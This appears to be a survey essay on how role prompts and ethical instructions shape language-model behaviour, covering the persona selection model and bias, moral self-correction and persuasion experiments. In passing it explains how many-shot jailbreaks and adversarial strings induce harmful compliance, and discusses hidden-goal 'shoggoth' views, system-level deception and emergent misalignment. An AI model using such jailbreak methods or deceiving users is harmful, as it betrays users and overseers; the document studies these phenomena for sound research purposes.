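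*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares role-play to the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and answers questions about it. A language model asked to "think of something" does not pick an object. It makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and every answer rules out some objects. If someone stops the game early and asks for the object, two runs from the same point may give different objects. In their view, the model likewise never settles on one character, and the conversation keeps narrowing the set of characters that still fit.

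People often cite the three accounts together, but they make different claims. On Andreas's account, a good model infers something about an author's beliefs and aims, so finding no such information in the model's hidden states would count against the account. Shanahan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to imply that the network represents its characters. Their account is mostly advice on how to describe the behaviour, so the same finding would not count against it. The account by janus is the broadest, since a simulator can also continue text that has no author in the usual sense, such as a weather station's log.

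The twenty-questions picture also explains why a role prompt leaves so much unsettled. "You are a nurse" specifies the speaker's occupation but not their country, experience or temperament, which may vary between runs.

### The persona selection model

All three accounts describe a model that predicts text. Today's assistants have also been through post-training, and Marks and colleagues set out to say what that changes. Their persona selection model has four parts:

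1. Pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the text. It includes many hypotheses about the character called "the Assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training works like evidence. Training on a response y to a request x gives more weight to the hypotheses on which the Assistant would say y, and less to the others.
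3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the words of the prompt continue to affect which Assistant appears.
4. To predict what the system will do, it therefore helps to ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues put this in words. Written as Bayes' theorem, it would be roughly

p(persona | training, prompt) ∝ p(persona) × p(training responses | persona) × p(prompt | persona)

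where ∝ means "is proportional to". Post-training and the prompt appear in the same way, as factors that multiply the odds. So a role prompt given to an assistant has to compete with everything that post-training contributed. One sentence may not be enough, but a long prompt can be. In a many-shot jailbreak, an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. On this account the attack works because the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies.

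*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant a privileged persona because post-training shifts the model's whole distribution towards it. No character has this status in *Simulators*, where characters come and go. The Assistant's status also limits role prompts. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that developers train assistants to keep one consistent voice, which removes some of a base model's flexibility to take on whatever personality the context suggests.

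Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming that the Assistant accounts for all of the system's behaviour, or that it is a single character who stays the same in every conversation. Post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on their account the model learns that the Assistant knows it. The model can also simulate the Assistant poorly, or stop simulating it altogether. Assistants asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times have eventually drifted into text that resembles pretraining data. When a user sends Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replies with the rest of a Python script, apparently because the same text appears in programs that call Anthropic's models.

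### Evidence from behaviour

If post-training refines a character from the pretraining text, assistants should have habits that are common in that text but that nobody deliberately trained into them. Marks and colleagues give several examples. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon and made worse decisions when it did, so it is hard to see why a developer would have trained for this.

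In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with text that ended in "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips.

The examples vary in strength. Most articles about human diet use the phrase "our ancestors", so a model could write it without representing any speaker. The paperclip reply followed a sentence that presupposed a secret goal, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do without that sentence. The blazer is better evidence because it fits a particular kind of person, one who makes deliveries and dresses for them.

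Much of the other evidence comes from training experiments. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The description alone was enough to produce the behaviour, and role prompts rely on the same effect.

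### Evidence that fits badly

AI assistants make some mistakes that don't look like anything a person would do. Models that could do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the R's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said yes.

Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the model's strange mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure, or may have used the number as part of a hidden code that has nothing to do with the character. Only the third explanation would count against their account. They think that most of the strange mistakes are of the first two kinds, and that the model is simulating a knowledgeable Assistant badly.

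They say the same about adversarial strings, near-nonsense text that researchers find by automated search and use to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Nobody would expect reading such a string to make a character more compliant. Marks and colleagues compare using one to getting the novel's author drunk.

The reply is reasonable for "strawberry", where the model seems not to know the answer. It is risky as a general defence, because almost any behaviour that no character would show can be attributed to poor simulation. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers discuss AI, raised a related objection to Marks and colleagues. Models trained to write insecure code become malicious in unrelated conversations, which Marks and colleagues count as support for the persona selection model. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the commenter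 argued that the persona selection model could have explained the result just as easily if the models had stayed harmless.

The response was that the relevant measure is the change from the original model. Suppose that 1% of speakers are malicious, and that a malicious speaker is five times as likely to write this sort of code. Seeing the code raises the probability of malice to about 5%. Most such speakers are still harmless, but malice is now nearly five times as likely, so a model that showed no increase would fit the data poorly. The commenter also granted that a second result was harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38.

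The commenter's larger point, that surprising predictions would be worth more than explanations made afterwards, still seems right. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to testing such a prediction. It trained models further on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. This supports the idea that models represent the Assistant much as they represent people in stories. The result isn't quite what the persona selection model predicts, though, since a story about somebody else gives no direct evidence about the Assistant.

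### Does anything act besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they lay out a range of views on whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character. At one end is the masked shoggoth, named after a drawing of a language model as a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. On this view, the model itself doesn't pursue goals, just as the laws of physics don't.

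| View | What acts besides the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The model itself, perhaps with alien goals | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks | Not always |
| Unfaithful actor | A second persona that plays the Assistant and distorts the part | No |
| Faithful actor | A second persona that plays the part straight | Yes, while it stays in character |
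| Operating system | Nothing | Yes |

Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a router selects between them. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or the router might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so neither character lies in the second case, but the system as a whole still deceives the user.

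When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the sentence as part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would. If the model were a "shoggoth", an alien agent with strong goals of its own behind the assistant character, it would presumably show some sign of those goals outside conversations, and it usually doesn't.

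The other observation comes from an experiment in which researchers wrote a user message that assigned one of two tasks by coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the message, it favoured whichever result led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

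A model that only predicts text should have no preference about how the coin lands, so the result rules out the strictest operating-system view. Defenders of that view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, and those who hold the shoggoth view can say that the model itself now has preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment decides between these explanations. Under either one, if the Assistant's preferences show up in a user's coin flip, they may also show up when a role prompt has the model play a pirate or a head nurse.

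In several replies on LessWrong, commenters accepted most of the account but questioned whether it would remain true. One, drawing on the *AI 2027* scenario, expected heavier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful outputs, to distort the Assistant. The commenter agreed that the result would still be descended from the Assistant but would look less and less like any persona in the pretraining text. Another asked why there should be nothing between a simple router and a full shoggoth, and Marks and colleagues answered that they had meant only to describe points on a spectrum. This second commenter also proposed training a probe on lies told by the Assistant to see whether it also detects deception of the Alice-and-Bob kind.

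*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* treats the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it is incomplete. A model trained to reason at length may generate an answer, write "wait", generate a few more and pick the best. This process is not part of any persona, though a persona can still influence which answers the model generates and which one it picks. For example, a friendly robot making coffee would not think of kicking a baby out of the way, or would reject the idea. But reinforcement learning also changes the process itself, and the essay argues that this introduces biases that no persona had. One commenter disagreed and expected the motives that earlier training had reinforced to persist as the model became more capable.

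Another objection is that some roles suit a language model better than others. *Role playing vs self modelling* takes up a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, one of the three people behind the persona selection model, over whether a model plays the Assistant in the same sense in which it could play John F. Kennedy. The essay argues that it does not, because a simulated Kennedy cannot sign a cheque or phone Jacqueline, and knows many programming languages that the real Kennedy did not. The Assistant role fits the model's situation better, since the Assistant expects users and coding tools and the model has both. The essay predicts that it would be fairly difficult to tell a model that it is Kennedy, train it on many coding tasks, and end up with a system that believes it is a president in the 1960s. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

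One commenter replied that this confuses the model with the character, since a model could in principle represent a baffled Kennedy. That seems right for a short exchange. Over a long one, the essay's point is consistent with the Bayesian formula, because each event that doesn't fit the role is evidence against that role.

Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they hadn't noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year. This was their impression, not a measurement.

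### Roles, moral vocabulary and cooperation

Early evidence on role prompts and morality comes from *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), which tested models that are now outdated. The paper builds on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists have found that liberals in the United States rely mainly on the first two, while conservatives rely more evenly on all five. Simmons asked whether a model would follow the same pattern when the prompt stated a political identity.

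Each prompt combined a situation, the word "liberal" or "conservative", and a verdict that the action was moral or immoral. The model then supplied reasons, about 50 words of them. With 3,000 situations, two identities and two verdicts, this made 12,000 prompts per model. Simmons measured the reasons by counting words from published lists:

P(f) = words linked to foundation f / words linked to any foundation

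and subtracted the conservative value from the liberal one, averaging over situations and verdicts. Five foundations, four models and three word lists gave 60 such differences. Of these, 49 went in the direction that the psychology predicts, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point.

One of the four models, Meta's OPT-30B, was a base model, so a stated identity can change moral vocabulary without any post-training. The effects were larger in the OPT family than in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, most of which had been trained further. But they were largest in GPT-3.5, so post-training doesn't simply weaken the effects. Among the OPT models, the effect tended to grow with size (r = 0.69), but there were only five models. The one with 13 billion weights also showed a smaller effect on care and fairness than the one with 6.7 billion.

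The experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The prompt fixed the verdict, so the identity could only change the reasons, and counting words doesn't show whether the reasons were any good. A model can also pick up the difference between two groups without imitating either group well. Simmons found that one of the GPT-3.5 models was further from the human consensus on which foundations a situation calls for than individual people usually are.

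Newer models also take on roles in ways that another program can detect. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) collected 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas, and trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas wrote each one. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 50.8% on text by Gemma and lowest on text by Qwen. Part of this accuracy probably comes from subject matter, since an agent described as a gardener will write about gardens.

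Roles seem to affect decisions less. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play a repeated game against GPT-4.1 mini. If both players split, each gets 3 points. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, each gets 1. The 20 personas ranged from a trusting student to a charming man interested only in profit. Both sides split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most of their games, regardless of temperature, while the two Gemma models varied much more.

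This looks like the Assistant's cooperativeness carrying over into the role. But splitting is also a good strategy for a selfish player in a repeated game, because 3 points every round is better than 5 points once followed by retaliation. Personas written as kind or dutiful cooperated most consistently, and those written as analytical were more likely to exploit the other player, although there were only two analytical personas.

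### Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

The advice to tell a model that it is an expert dates from base models. Even then the evidence for it was weak, since Reynolds and McDonell's "masterful French translator" prompt did no better than a bare layout on the larger of the two models they tested.

In 2024 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues published a much larger test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles, including occupations and relationships such as friend or parent, on 2,410 factual questions with four model families. Overall, adding a role did not improve accuracy. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy a good deal, but their methods for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

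Most of the gain from choosing roles in hindsight could be luck. If 162 roles amounted to 162 independent tries, a model that gets a question right one time in fifty would have a 96% chance of getting it right at least once.

A team at the Wharton School reported a similar result in *Playing Pretend* in December 2025. They gave six models graduate-level multiple-choice questions in fields such as science and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference to its accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler generally lowered accuracy. These models are at least a year old, and multiple-choice questions don't test most of what people ask experts for, such as judging what matters in a messy case.

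Roles can also affect accuracy in unexpected ways. Leon and colleagues describe an experiment in which an Italian model playing a pirate sometimes came surprisingly close to the correct square root by working through the steps, while the model's default prompt produced the largest error.

### Why tone changes more easily than knowledge

A role prompt changes how much weight the model gives to different kinds of speakers, so it matters most where those speakers differ. Nurses, pirates and lawyers write very differently, and liberals and conservatives give different reasons for the same verdict. But nearly all of them agree on the boiling point of water, so shifting weight among them changes the style of the answer but not the temperature it gives.

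A role prompt can call for a more knowledgeable speaker, but that speaker's knowledge is limited to what the model has learned. The prompt "You are a physics expert" does not add physics knowledge to the model's weights. Similarly, a novelist can write a character who knows less than the novelist, but cannot give a character the right answer to a question that the novelist can't solve. Marks and colleagues make the same point about the Assistant, whose performance depends on what the underlying model can do.

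An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the lopsided results in the Wharton report. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly when it simulates a competent speaker and 30% when it simulates an incompetent one. Post-training has already made the model very likely to simulate a competent speaker by default.

| Model and prompt | Probability of a competent speaker | Accuracy |
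|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no role | 0.95 | 68% |
| Assistant, expert role | 0.99 | 70% |
| Assistant, toddler role | 0.20 | 38% |
| Base model, no role | 0.40 | 46% |
| Base model, expert role | 0.90 | 66% |

The expert role raises the assistant's score by less than two points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment, while the toddler role lowers it by thirty. The expert role raises the base model's score by twenty points. This would explain why the advice seemed sensible when people were prompting base models. Those models could often write good code, for example, but did not always, because much of the code in their training text was bad.

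The argument allows for exceptions. A role can lead the model to work through a problem before answering, as the pirate role did, and so produce a better answer with the same weights. A role can also clarify what the question means. A British nurse asked for a normal blood sugar level would answer in millimoles per litre, and an American nurse would answer in milligrams per decilitre. The model has learned both figures, and the role determines which one is useful.

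## What ethical instructions change in model behaviour

Unlike a role prompt, an ethical instruction specifies the desired behaviour directly. An instruction to avoid stereotypes can only work if the model has learned to distinguish stereotyped answers from others, and if the instruction makes the others more likely. Experiments from 2021 suggest that small models could often distinguish them but did not respond to the instruction.

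### Recognising bias and ignoring advice

Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical-Advice Taker*, tested RoBERTa-large, a network with about 355 million weights that learns by filling in missing words. They used a version further trained to answer questions about a short text. In one story, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man. The question is who sneaked across the border illegally, which the story doesn't say. Before the question, the researchers inserted a sentence of advice, for example that judging someone's criminality by their religion is discrimination. A model that followed the advice would favour neither man.

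The advice did not lower the model's bias, and the model also did not respond properly to advice that recommended discriminating. Larger question-answering models built on T5, a Google model family with up to 11 billion weights, failed too, and bias tended to increase with size. After training on a few thousand examples about religion, RoBERTa followed advice on new questions about religion. Some of this ability carried over to ethnicity but almost none to gender, so the model had probably not connected the advice to a general idea of discrimination.

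Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked whether models recognise bad text when they see it. They tested GPT-2 and T5 without any post-training. Each prompt contained a passage and a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and the model's answer was

p(threat | passage) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The researchers did this for six attributes, including threats, profanity and hateful language. Answers from the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, matched those of an automatic toxicity classifier 72.7% of the time on average, and answers from the largest T5 matched 87.3% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The researchers used the passages the classifier had rated highest and lowest, so most were clear cases.

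They then used this knowledge to make the output less toxic, without asking the model to behave well. Their method computes the probability of each possible next word w twice, once after the ordinary prompt x and once after a version that announces, for example, hateful language. The difference is

Δ = p(w | x) − p(w | announcement, x)

If Δ is negative, the announcement has made the word more likely, and the method multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. Other words keep their probabilities relative to one another. With λ = 100, human judges found the six attributes in an average of 12.7% of GPT-2's continuations, down from 25.2%.

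Schick and colleagues used an indirect method to get inoffensive text, and they explained why they didn't simply ask for it. People write "The following text is not racist" before text that someone might take as racist, not before "the sun is shining". On the Bayesian account, the sentence is evidence that race is about to come up. A base model can therefore be able to identify racist text and still follow the disclaimer with text that is close to racist. Models of the time also handled the word "not" badly.

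The indirect method also worked on RoBERTa-large. Given pairs of sentences, the model preferred the more stereotyped one 65.5% of the time before the correction and 58.8% after it, where 50% would mean no preference. The model therefore contained usable information about stereotypes, even though the same kind of model had not changed its answers in response to ethical advice in Zhao and colleagues' study. However, the two teams used different tests, and Zhao and colleagues had trained their model further.

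Larger models began to respond to instructions in ordinary language. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) gave GPT-3 solved examples with biased answers and found that adding an instruction to be fair reduced the bias in its answers.

### Ganguli and colleagues' three tests

The best-known experiment on ethical instructions used models that are now several generations old. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight sizes of Anthropic model, from 810 million to 175 billion weights. All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and training rewards the kind they prefer. The researchers call it moral self-correction when a model produces less harmful output because it was prompted to.

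Each test had three main conditions:

- The prompt contained only the question.
- The prompt added an instruction, such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on ..."
- The prompt added the instruction, and the model also wrote out how it might avoid bias before it answered.

The first test used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 questions. In one, a grandfather and his grandson try to book an Uber, and the model must say who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A bias score of 0 means no overall lean, 1 means every answer fits a negative stereotype, and −1 means every answer contradicts one. Without an ethical instruction, the score stayed near 0 in models with fewer than 22 billion weights and rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. In the model with 175 billion weights, adding the instruction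 lowered the score by about 43%, and combining it with written reasoning lowered the score by about 84%.

In the second test, the model filled in a pronoun, as in a sentence about a nurse telling a patient that "_ shift" was about to end. The researchers correlated the model's probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each occupation. With no instruction, the correlation was about 0.6. With the instruction and written reasoning, the correlation in the largest model fell almost to 0, mostly because the model switched to "their". A fourth prompt instead stated the percentage of female pronouns to use for each occupation, and the correlation rose almost to 1. Because that prompt supplied the numbers, the result shows that the model could follow an instruction, but not that it had learned the employment statistics.

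The third test used records of American law students from the 1990s. A professor describes an applicant's race, sex, grades and entrance score, and asks whether to admit the applicant to a class. The researchers changed only the race and measured

gap = average of [p(admit | Black) − p(admit | white)]

With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which outcome is better, and noted that favouring a disadvantaged group may be justified in some contexts. But the instruction was to make recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", and a gap in either direction doesn't meet that request. American writing about fairness in admissions is often about affirmative action, so the request may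 have made such reasoning more likely, though the experiment didn't test this.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at about 22 billion weights. BBQ is weak evidence for that threshold, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct. The pronoun test is stronger evidence, because the correlation without an instruction was about the same in models of every size, and the instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion weights.

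### How the effect grew with training

The researchers also tested each model at intervals during RLHF, from 50 to 1,000 training steps. In the law-school test, the largest model's results depended heavily on the number of steps. At 50 steps, the model given the instruction was still 15 points less likely to admit Black students. It reached parity at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit them. With written reasoning, the gap was about 5 points against Black students at 50 steps and closed at about 200. With no instruction, the gap narrowed during training but never closed.

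On BBQ, more training lowered the bias score in all three conditions, and lowered it most when the model had the instruction without written reasoning. In the pronoun test, training beyond the first 50 steps made no clear difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that choosing a pronoun is an easier task, so there was little left to learn.

These results fit the selection view. None of the stereotyping and law-school instructions defined bias or discrimination, or told the model how the researchers would score its answers. A dozen words can't teach a network what a stereotype is, so the model must have learned the concept earlier. Ganguli and colleagues thought the model learned it from human writing, which contains many examples of stereotyping and perhaps fewer of people noticing and correcting it.

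The prompt's effect grew during RLHF, which suggests that it did not depend on pretraining alone. Further training evidently made the model more likely to act on the request, and may also have taught it some of the concept. The largest models had relatively little bias about race, gender identity and sexual orientation to begin with, and the researchers suspected that people collecting the feedback had often tried to provoke the models on those subjects. The experiment cannot show what the base model would have done, because the earliest version tested had already had 50 steps of RLHF.

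### Smaller models and requests for bias

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reused the prompts on models with 355 million to 70 billion weights and found a threshold lower than 22 billion. Every model with at least 3.8 billion weights improved when given the instruction. The smallest of these, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat all the Llama 2 models on BBQ, including one with 70 billion weights, which Liu and colleagues attributed to Phi-3's safety training. The three models that failed, two versions of GPT-2 and OLMo, were the smallest, but they were also base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

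More specific instructions worked better. Asking smaller models to avoid "gender stereotypes for a given occupation" helped more than asking them not to be biased. Telling models to use "they" produced perfect scores in every model with at least 3.8 billion weights, as expected, because that instruction contains the answer. The 70-billion-weight model did nearly as well without being given the answer, so it probably needed less guidance on how to avoid a stereotype.

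Liu and colleagues also gave the models the opposite instruction, "Please ensure your answer is biased". The Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion weights became less fair on every task. The selection view would predict this, since a model that has learned both kinds of answer can produce either on request. Phi-3 became less fair on questions about religion and appearance but fairer in its choice of pronouns, and the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights did the opposite. Perhaps safety training had taught these two models to resist some such requests, but not reliably.

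### When caution looks like fairness

The unbiased answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is always some version of "unknown", so a model can get a perfect score on them by always giving that answer. To catch this, BBQ includes a second version of each story with enough information to answer the question. If the story adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, the correct answer is the grandson, and answering "unknown" is an error rather than a sign of fairness.

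*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models warned about possible bias often chose "unknown" even when the story contained the answer. The bias score counted this as an improvement. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same trade-off. With a self-debiasing prompt, Llama 3.1 answered 88% of the ambiguous questions correctly but only 73% of the unambiguous ones. Another method in the comparison scored 57% on the ambiguous questions and 90% on the unambiguous ones.

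Ganguli and colleagues' result doesn't seem to be an artefact of this kind, because their models stayed accurate on the unambiguous questions in all conditions. But the later findings suggest that telling a model to avoid bias can make it answer like a hesitant person rather than a fair one. A test with only ambiguous questions, like the one Liu and colleagues used, can't distinguish the two.

### Four models under social pressure

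In all these tests, the model gives one answer at a time. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) instead reports over 600 simulations in which ten copies of a model talked to one another for 16 turns. A scripted facilitator began with harmless topics and moved on to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. Each copy, or agent, could speak to the group, whisper to another agent or write a private monologue.

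The simulations used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Japanese and English. The agents received one of four texts:

- The control text told the agent only that it was a member of the group.
- The rules text gave four orders, such as "Do not pressure other members".
- The reasons text covered the same ground and explained why each point mattered, for example that a group loses information when minorities go silent.
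- The virtue text described the agent as "a thoughtful, empathetic person" and told it to trust its own judgement. It is partly a role prompt.

Fukui's main outcome was a dissociation index, meant to capture a split between what the agents wrote privately and how they behaved in public:

index = z(private monologue) + z(protective language) − z(sexual content)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that language. Based on an earlier study of Llama in Japanese, Fukui expected the rules to raise the index above the control, adding reasons to bring it back down, and the virtue text to raise it above the control as well.

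| Model | In Japanese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rules and virtue text raised the index; reasons lowered it compared with rules | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o mini | No clear effect | Rules possibly lowered it |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | No clear effect | Rules possibly lowered it; reasons possibly raised it compared with rules |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rules possibly raised it | Reasons possibly raised it compared with rules |

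If a lower index is better, as Fukui assumes, then the rules made Llama's behaviour in Japanese worse and adding reasons helped. The effects were moderately large, at 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. Only these three of the study's 24 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Sixteen were inconclusive, and the other five are marked "possibly" in the table. The Bayes factors supporting those five are hard to trust, because one comparison with an effect of exactly 0.00 still got a factor that slightly favoured an effect.

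A more basic problem with the index is that it rises when agents use more protective language and less sexual content, which is what the instructions asked for. Some of Llama's apparent dissociation may therefore be obedience, and a fall in the index might mean either that the agents were less conflicted or that they were more willing to discuss sex.

In the transcripts, when the facilitator told the agents to describe their sexual desires, agents running on GPT-4o mini kept discussing watercolours and crayons, as they did throughout the simulation. A Llama agent that had received the rules text wrote privately that the topic was uncomfortable, but that it would comply because the facility's rules "must be absolutely followed". The rules text did tell agents to follow its rules strictly, but those rules prohibited sexual topics. One excerpt is weak evidence, but the wording may have made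 the model more likely to produce a generally obedient character, who would also obey the facilitator.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied most with the wording. Its index averaged 0.66 in Japanese and 0.72 in English with the reasons text, and −0.88 and −0.67 with the virtue text. Each condition had 15 runs, and these gaps are about three-quarters of a standard deviation between runs. Fukui infers that models which deliberate more are more sensitive to the form of an instruction. However, deliberation was measured by counting keywords, including common words such as "if" and "but", and Claude wrote far more text than the other models. Qwen used more of these keywords per thousand characters than Claude.

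GPT-4o mini generally repeated the wording of its instructions most closely and had the lowest deliberation scores. Across the experimental conditions, repeating an instruction's vocabulary did not correlate significantly with any of Fukui's measures of ethical processing, so the presence of ethical words in a response may not show that an ethical instruction worked.

All the agents, including those given the control text, also received a long block of alignment instructions. The study therefore measures the effect of adding an ethical text to a prompt that already contains many ethical instructions, so it is not surprising that the added text often had no effect.

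Language affected the results too. Fukui's companion study, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), includes simulations in 16 languages. Alignment instructions made group behaviour safer in eight languages, but had no effect or made it worse in the other eight. Ganguli and colleagues had tested only American English and expected their findings to carry over to other languages if the training data contained the relevant ideas of harm and the model could follow instructions in the language. One or both conditions may often fail, though the two studies measured very different things.

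### Stated values and donations

An ethical framing can also state a value without asking for anything. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-García and colleagues studied this with Moral Foundations Theory, which Simmons had used to compare liberal and conservative prompts. They searched for short sentences that made a GPT-3 model score as high as possible on one moral foundation in a standard questionnaire. Then they put each sentence before a conversation in which someone asks the model to donate to the charity Save the Children.

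| Sentence in the prompt | Average donation | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." (loyalty) | $145 | $6 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." (purity) | $112 | $15 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." (fairness) | $108 | $17 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." (authority) | $98 | $36 |
| "You are politically liberal." | $96 | $8 |
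| None | $93 | $15 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." (harm) | $88 | $35 |
| "You are politically moderate." | $79 | $10 |
| "You are politically conservative." | $24 | $51 |

Donations were 39% smaller with the harm sentence than with the loyalty sentence. Nearly all of this difference comes from the loyalty sentence, since donations with the harm sentence, though they varied a lot, were close to those with no sentence. The loyalty sentence describes someone willing to die for others, so it may have raised donations by suggesting self-sacrifice, whatever its effect on the model's loyalty score. Separating the effect of self-sacrifice from that of loyalty would require several differently worded sentences for each foundation.

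When told "You are politically conservative", the model refused to donate anything in seven of ten runs, although Abdulhai and colleagues cite evidence that American conservatives give more than liberals. On the questionnaire, the same sentence made the model's answers less like those of real conservatives than they were with no prompt. The researchers suggest that the model may have absorbed a caricature of conservatives from its training text. On the selection view, this would mean that a prompt selects a group as people write about it, including the group's opponents. The same could apply to ethical instructions, because the web has many unflattering portraits of moralists.

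The model is old and donations were the only behaviour tested. But the experiment shows that a sentence about values can change a decision without mentioning it.

### Naming an ethical theory

Some prompts name a whole moral theory. Utilitarianism judges an action by its outcomes, deontology by whether it follows moral rules, and virtue ethics by what a person of good character would do. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives the example of lying, which a deontologist considers wrong in itself but a utilitarian would allow if it prevents harm. These theories are promising cases for selection because philosophers have written about all three at length, so a model almost certainly encountered them in pretraining.

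In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) told models to adopt each ethical theory and gave them the moral foundations questionnaire. GPT-4o's answers shifted most under utilitarianism. Mistral 7B's answers shifted more than GPT-4o's, with its lowest scores under utilitarianism and its highest under virtue ethics. Claude 3 Haiku's answers barely changed. Only these three models can be compared, because the others refused to answer much of the questionnaire.

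In the same paper, however, Claude 3 Haiku's decisions were the easiest to reverse by argument. Huang and colleagues gave models 100 dilemmas with no clear right answer, then had a second model argue for the option that the first had rejected. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B reversed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas. So an argument about a particular dilemma can change a model's decision even when naming a moral theory does not.

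When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the probability of Claude's chosen action changed by 0.49 on average in ambiguous dilemmas, but by only 0.06 in dilemmas with a clear answer. The log-odds formula for personas predicts the same pattern.

### Wording that was not meant to matter

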